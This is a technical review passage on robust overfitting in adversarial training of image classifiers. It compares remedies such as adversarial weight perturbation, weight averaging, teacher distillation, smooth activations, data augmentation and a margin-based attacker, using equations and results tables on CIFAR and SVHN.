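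Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, measured how flat the loss surface is during adversarial training by moving the weights of a PreAct ResNet-18 in random directions and recording the change in adversarial loss. Two earlier groups had tried this and found no clear pattern. They had generated adversarial images once, against the original network, and reused them for every changed network, which underestimates the loss. Wu and colleagues generated new images after each change.

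Robust test accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked at epoch 103. The loss surface was flat before the peak and became steadily sharper afterwards, as the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew. The same happened with other architectures, datasets and learning rate schedules. TRADES, MART and training with extra unlabelled data also gave flatter surfaces and smaller gaps than standard adversarial training. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz et al., 2021) similarly compares flatness with robust test loss across about ten variants of adversarial training.

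These are correlations, so Wu and colleagues designed a method that flattens the surface directly. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) attacks the weights as well as the images:

$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_{w+v}(x_i'),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $w_l$ stands for the weights of layer *l* and $v_l$ for their perturbation. The limit is relative to the size of each layer's weights because absolute sizes mean little in a ReLU network. Multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output unchanged. Each update has four steps:

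1. PGD attacks the images in the batch.
2. One gradient step moves the weights in the direction that most increases the average loss on those attacked images, up to the limit γ.
3. The network computes the gradient of the loss at the perturbed weights.
4. Training removes the perturbation and applies this gradient to the original weights.

A weight perturbation affects the whole batch, while an image perturbation affects only one example. Perturbing the weights adds about 8% to the training time. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which also perturbs the weights, prevented the late fall in two of Yan and colleagues' networks.

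The table gives robust accuracy for a PreAct ResNet-18 after 200 epochs, under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Standard adversarial training, best to last | With AWP, best to last |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79% to 44.44% | 55.39% to 54.73% |
| CIFAR-100 | 27.22% to 20.82% | 30.71% to 30.28% |
| SVHN | 53.36% to 44.49% | 59.12% to 55.87% |

AWP almost eliminated the fall in robust accuracy late in training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and reduced it from 8.9 points to 3.3 on SVHN. It also raised the peak on all three datasets, by 2.6 to 5.8 points. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) nevertheless attributes most of AWP's benefit to suppressing the fall. In its experiments, small weight perturbations raised the peak somewhat and large ones lowered it considerably.

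A flat surface is not enough for good test robustness. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, the early-stopped network had the flattest surface and the smallest gap but not the highest robust test accuracy, because its robust training accuracy was only about 60%. Random weight perturbations could also flatten the surface as much as AWP did, but only when they were as large as the weights themselves, 200 times the size AWP needed. At that size, training became so difficult that robust accuracy fell on both training and test data.

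The theoretical support for AWP is weaker than the experiments. Wu and colleagues use a PAC-Bayes bound, a guarantee about networks with random noise *u* added to their weights. For robust error ρ on *n* training examples, the bound on expected test error is

$$\rho(w)+\Big\{\mathbb E_u[\rho(w+u)]-\rho(w)\Big\}+4\sqrt{\frac1n\Big(\frac{1}{2\alpha}+\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\Big)}$$

The noise in each weight has a standard deviation of α times the length of the weight vector, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. The term in braces measures sharpness, and AWP reduces a worst-case version of it. But on the wide networks, AWP used perturbations only 0.5% as long as the weight vector. In a network with 11 million weights, random noise of that total length corresponds to an α of about 0.0000015. The last term is then about 10, which makes the bound uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed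 1. Random noise of this size also barely changed the loss of an ordinary adversarially trained network, so the term in braces would be small with or without AWP.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network whose weights are a running average of the weights during training:

$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

The averaged network θ′ is used only for testing. If the weights bounce back and forth across a low point of the loss, their average lies closer to the middle, where the loss surface is usually flatter.

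The decay rate τ determines how far back the average reaches. *Improving Robust Generalization by Direct PAC-Bayesian Bound Minimization* (2022) gives 0.995 as the common choice. Training on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images takes 391 updates per epoch, so at this rate 86% of the average comes from the latest epoch. An averaged network at epoch 150 therefore contains almost nothing of the weights from a peak at epoch 100. With a rate of 0.9999, the average would cover about 26 epochs.

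This calculation fits the results in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi et al., 2021). Weight averaging improved the robust accuracy of a wide network (WRN-28-10) on CIFAR-10, but the averaged network still overfitted. After the learning rate dropped, the average included more and more overfitted weights, and the averaged network's robust accuracy fell too.

### Distillation

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, combined weight averaging with distillation, in which a student network learns from a teacher's class probabilities. Wei and colleagues write the loss for adversarial training with one teacher as

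$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x+\delta)/T,\ f_{\theta_0}(x+\delta)/T\big)$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the teacher's weights and the temperature *T* divides the logits before they become probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for a picture of a car are 4 for "car", 2 for "truck" and 0 for "frog". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%. At a temperature of 2, they are 67%, 24% and 9%, so the student gets a softer target that still ranks "truck" above "frog".

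Chen and colleagues distilled from two teachers, one trained adversarially and the other naturally. According to AI-SCHOLAR's *A Smoothing Method For Robust Overfitting Suppression*, the loss is a weighted sum of the ordinary adversarial loss and one distillation loss for each teacher. Chen and colleagues reported gains of 0.22 to 2.03 points in robust accuracy and 3.72 to 6.68 points in clean accuracy across five datasets, two kinds of perturbation and three training methods. The naturally trained teacher may account for some of the gain in clean accuracy.

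Wei and colleagues report a much larger gain for the same work, from 41% to 48% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The difference probably comes from the choice of checkpoint. A seven-point gain is about the size of the late fall in robust accuracy, which suggests a comparison at the end of training, while a gain of at most two points suggests a comparison with early-stopped networks. If so, the combination mainly prevents the fall and raises the peak only a little.

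Researchers disagree about which part of the combination prevents overfitting. Chen and colleagues started averaging at the first drop in the learning rate, just as overfitting begins. Dong and colleagues found that the combination no longer prevented overfitting consistently when they changed the starting epoch or the decay rate. Distillation from a robust teacher was enough by itself if they tuned its settings properly. When they added averaging and the second teacher to the tuned distillation, the fall stayed close to zero regardless of the averaging settings.

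### Why robust teachers can fail

A more robust teacher does not always produce a more robust student. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung distilled a network into a new copy of itself. A teacher from the most robust epoch reduced the student's overfitting, while one from the end of training made it worse. But among publicly available robust networks, teachers with higher AutoAttack accuracy tended to produce less robust students.

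Lee and Chung trace the failures to training images that a student cannot learn to classify robustly. They trained 60 networks of each architecture on CIFAR-10, using six training methods with ten random starts each, and tested each network at its most robust epoch. They call an image unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 networks misclassified it.

| Architecture | Images that all 60 networks misclassified | Images that all 60 classified correctly |
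|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WRN-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

They conclude that larger networks can represent robust features that smaller ones cannot. Larger networks may also simply have memorised more of their training images by the time they reach their peak. The number of images that every network classified correctly did not grow with size (right-hand column), which is some reason for caution.

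Their theory explains how a confident teacher can do harm. In a two-class problem, let *z* be the student's margin for the correct class on an attacked image, and let *q* be the probability that the teacher gives that class. The derivative of the distillation loss with respect to *z* is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}-q$$

If the student cannot detect the feature that identifies the image, *z* starts near zero and the derivative is 0.5 − *q*. If the teacher cannot classify the image either, *q* = 0.5 and the derivative is zero, so the student's margin stays where it is. If the teacher is confident, *q* is close to 1 and the derivative is about −0.5, the same as with a one-hot label. The student can then raise its margin only by memorising the noise in that image.

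Lee and Chung proved both outcomes for a two-layer network whose inputs consist of one signal patch and several noise patches, a model similar to Li and Li's. Robust test error approaches zero if the teacher's predictions are uncertain, but is at least about one half if they are confident, because an attacker can exploit the memorised noise on new inputs. In this model, ordinary adversarial training generalises robustly if every example is learnable, but fails to if a few are not.

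The theorem covers very few unlearnable examples, at most about the logarithm of the number of dimensions. For 50,000 examples, the theory requires roughly 2.5 billion dimensions, so the limit is around 20 unlearnable examples, whereas ResNet-18 had 5,217. In experiments with larger shares, Lee and Chung replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in CIFAR-10 subsets with unlearnable ones and trained ResNet-18 students. Robust test accuracy fell further as the share grew, both in ordinary adversarial training and with a confident teacher. With an unsure teacher, robust test accuracy stayed stable and robust training accuracy levelled off below 100%, so the student apparently did not fit the unlearnable images.

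They also tried five distillation methods with each of two teachers. Entropy measures a teacher's uncertainty about the unlearnable images, from 0 (all probability on one class) to 2.30 (equal probability on all ten classes). The other figures are averages over the five methods.

| Teacher's entropy | Clean accuracy, last | PGD accuracy, last | AutoAttack accuracy, last | Late fall in robust accuracy |
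|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.059 | 84.33% | 42.46% | 40.68% | 7.23 points |
| 1.882 | 85.10% | 54.97% | 50.59% | 0.53 points |

The choice of teacher made far more difference than the choice of method. If the PGD accuracies and the late falls come from the same attack, the less confident teacher also raised the peak by about six points. However, the two teachers differ in more than confidence. The more confident one is a very large network (WRN-70-16) and, judging by its published name, was trained on 100 million generated images. Varying the temperature of a single teacher would better test the effect of confidence. Dong and colleagues' tuned distillation comes close to this test, and their results are consistent with this result.

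Distillation with an uncertain teacher resembles label smoothing scaled by image difficulty, because both soften the targets of hard images most. Distillation doesn't need a separate ranking of the images, because the teacher's uncertainty determines how much to soften each target.

### Activation functions with low curvature

An activation function is the non-linear step that a network applies to the output of each unit. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and keeps positive ones, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021) compared ReLU with smooth functions, whose slope changes gradually, and defined curvature as the largest value of the second derivative.

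The curvature of the activation function affects how quickly an attack gains strength as it moves away from the original image. Suppose the wrong class's score is 1 below the correct class's, and the gap initially closes by 1 per unit of perturbation, a rate that increases by ν per unit. The attack then needs a perturbation of size 1 if ν is zero, 0.83 if ν is 0.5 and 0.62 if ν is 2. In a two-layer network, ν depends directly on the second derivative of the activation function. Singla and colleagues present this link between curvature and robustness only as intuition, and it doesn't explain why robustness declines during training.

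A ResNet-18 was trained for 200 epochs with each function and tested with 20 steps of PGD from five starting points. The curvatures in the table follow from the functions' formulas.

| Activation | Curvature | CIFAR-10, best to last | Robust training accuracy, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 2.0 | 50.31% to 47.21% | 92.27% | 22.48% to 18.62% |
| ReLU | Not defined | 51.06% to 49.25% | 82.46% | 25.91% to 18.81% |
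| GELU | 0.8 | 50.15% to 49.31% | 65.45% | 26.33% to 21.56% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 49.41% to 48.91% | 56.15% | 25.82% to 24.29% |

SiLU, the activation function with the lowest curvature, almost stopped the late fall in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. But its robust accuracy was 1.7 points lower than ReLU's at the best checkpoint and slightly lower at the last. On CIFAR-100, SiLU was clearly more robust than ReLU at the last checkpoint and about equal at the best. On both datasets, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank mainly because the network fitted its training data less closely.

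A small robust gap is a poor goal in itself. In a version of SiLU with adjustable curvature, lowering the curvature from 5 to 0.25 reduced the gap at the end of training on CIFAR-10 from 38.6 points to 1.8, but robust test accuracy also fell, from 50.63% to 45.24%.

Smoothness itself does not seem to matter. Leaky ReLU has a kink like ReLU's, but multiplies negative values by a constant *k* instead of setting them to zero. With *k* = 0.5, its slope changes half as much at the kink. The gap fell from 33.0 points to 4.0, while robust test accuracy dropped by less than a point.

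SiLU's advantage over ReLU also depended on network size. A Wide ResNet with SiLU and a width factor of 4 was as robust as one with ReLU and a factor of 15. At the largest widths the two were about equally robust, so low curvature may do little for the large networks that reach the highest robustness.

### Augmentation and extra data

Rice and colleagues concluded in 2020 that no remedy "in isolation" improved significantly on early stopping. But in 2021, Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmentation could greatly improve robust accuracy when they combined it with weight averaging. The augmentations that worked best built a new image from parts of others. CutMix, for example, pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image fills.

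Combining augmentation with averaging probably works because each reduces a problem that limits the other. Averaging helps most when the networks are about equally robust but make different mistakes. During robust overfitting, each network is worse than the one before, so a long average includes many poor ones. Augmentation delays or prevents this decline, so there are more good networks to average. Augmentation alone makes the training images harder to fit, and in the 2020 experiments this lowered peak robustness about as much as augmentation raised it.

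Later work designed augmentations specifically for adversarial training, including DAJAT and CropShift. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) lists both alongside CutMix and says their purpose is to increase the diversity of the data. Li and Spratling introduced CropShift in 2023, and their work suggests that a well-chosen augmentation can help without weight averaging.

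Adding new images reduces robust overfitting more than adding altered copies of existing ones. When Rebuffi and colleagues added images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection from the web, the robust overfitting of their WRN-28-10 disappeared. This fits the theory that robustness requires more data than ordinary accuracy. Weight averaging still improved the network, so its benefit does not come entirely from reducing overfitting.

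Suitable extra photographs are not always available, so other methods train on artificial images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures step by step. A diffusion model can supply many times more images than the 50,000 in CIFAR-10's training set, so the network trains on each image less often and is less likely to memorise it. But the diffusion model learned from a limited set of photographs, so a million generated images carry less new information than a million real ones.

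Training at this scale takes far more computation and does not always produce a good teacher. The confident teacher that caused a late fall of 7.23 points was itself highly robust. Its confidence is an advantage in a large network with the features to justify it, and a problem only for a smaller student that lacks those features.

Other remedies help less when a network is trained with extra data. In Wu and colleagues' 2020 experiments, AWP raised the AutoAttack accuracy of a WRN-28-10 trained with additional unlabelled images only from 59.53% to 60.05%, then the highest result on AutoAttack's leaderboard, and reduced its clean accuracy from 89.69% to 88.25%. AWP improved AutoAttack accuracy more, from 54.92% to 57.39%, on a network of the same size pre-trained on other data.

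### Giving the attacker a different goal

Standard adversarial training is a zero-sum game because the attacker tries to increase the loss that the trainer tries to reduce. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) argue that this setup is a mistake.

The trainer tries to reduce classification errors and the attacker tries to cause them, but an error count has no useful gradient, so adversarial training uses cross-entropy instead. This is sound for the trainer because whenever the network makes a mistake, the correct class has a probability of at most one half and the loss is at least 0.69. A low average loss therefore guarantees few errors. The attacker has no such guarantee, because a perturbation with a high loss need not cause an error.

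Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image with three possible classes:

| Perturbation | Correct class | First wrong class | Second wrong class | Cross-entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | 0.92 | Correct |
| B | 45% | 50% | 5% | 0.80 | Error |

An attacker that maximises cross-entropy chooses A and misses the adversarial example. Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximise the margin by which some wrong class beats the correct one, while the trainer still minimises cross-entropy:

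$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_i \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i^*),y_i\big),\qquad \delta_i^*\in\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\ \max_{j\ne y_i}\Big[f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_j-f_\theta(x_i+\delta)_{y_i}\Big]$$

If the largest margin is positive, the perturbation that produces it causes an error. If it is negative, no permitted perturbation does. The BETA algorithm attacks each wrong class separately and keeps the perturbation with the largest margin. On CIFAR-10 this means nine attacks per image instead of one, although they can run in parallel.

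Robey and colleagues report that training with the BETA attack avoids robust overfitting, although it does not clearly raise peak robust accuracy. They also report that BETA matches and sometimes outperforms leading attacks. In the comparison with AutoAttack in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, BETA used 30 steps from a single start, while AutoAttack used 100 steps and five restarts.

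The flaw in the attacker's goal probably doesn't explain robust overfitting by itself. With only two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the margin in favour of the wrong class does, so maximising either one gives the same perturbation. Yet Donhauser and colleagues found that adversarially trained two-class linear classifiers lost robustness when training continued for too long. BETA more likely helps because it gives the attacker more power after the learning rate drops, a remedy that Wang and colleagues derived from their account of a trainer that outpaces the attacker. Training with a cross-entropy attack that uses as much compute as BETA would help to distinguish the two explanations.

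### Raising the peak or preventing the fall

The table gives the clearest comparison of gains in peak robust accuracy, with AWP and the feature-based method ATFS each added to the same three base methods. All results are for WRN-34-10 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Base method | Without and with AWP | Without and with ATFS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.60% to 54.04% | 44.04% to 51.60% |
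| TRADES | 53.08% to 56.17% | 53.08% to 53.42% |
| MART | 51.10% to 54.23% | 51.69% to 52.69% |

Every base method was 1.5 to 2.8 points more robust with AWP than with ATFS. ATFS has the larger gain over standard training only because its baseline was weak. The AWP networks also benefited from a better weight decay, which alone brought TRADES to 53.83% in Pang and colleagues' experiments, so AWP itself probably added closer to 2.3 points than 3.1 to TRADES. Wu and colleagues also picked the best checkpoint on test data, separately for each attack, whereas Li and colleagues used a validation set.

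For smaller networks, results from both checkpoints show how each remedy affects peak robust accuracy and the drop that follows. All the results are for ResNet-18 or PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but the attacks differ, so only rows with the same attack are comparable.

| Remedy | Attack | Change in the peak (points) | Late fall without and with the remedy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | PGD | +2.6 | 8.4 to 0.7 |
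| SiLU instead of ReLU | PGD | −1.7 | 1.8 to 0.5 |
| MLCAT with weight perturbation | AutoAttack | +2.7 | 5.9 to 0.4 |
| Temporal ensembling | AutoAttack | +2.9 | 5.9 to 1.0 |

Weight perturbation and well-chosen soft labels raise peak robust accuracy by two to three points and remove most of the decline that follows. Low-curvature activations remove the decline but can lower the peak, and BETA leaves the peak roughly unchanged. Extra data has the largest effect on the peak. Even without AWP, the WRN-28-10 trained on additional unlabelled images reached 59.53% under AutoAttack, 3.4 points more than the best of the deeper WRN-34-10 networks in the comparison.

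A remedy that prevents robust accuracy from falling can be worth using even if it doesn't raise the peak. In Singla and colleagues' ReLU network, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 81.62% at the most robust checkpoint to 83.73% at the end of training, while robust accuracy fell by 1.8 points. Stopping at the earlier checkpoint preserves robust accuracy but gives up the gain in clean accuracy. The students of the low-confidence teacher mostly avoided this trade-off, finishing with 85.10% clean accuracy and robust accuracy only half a point below its peak.
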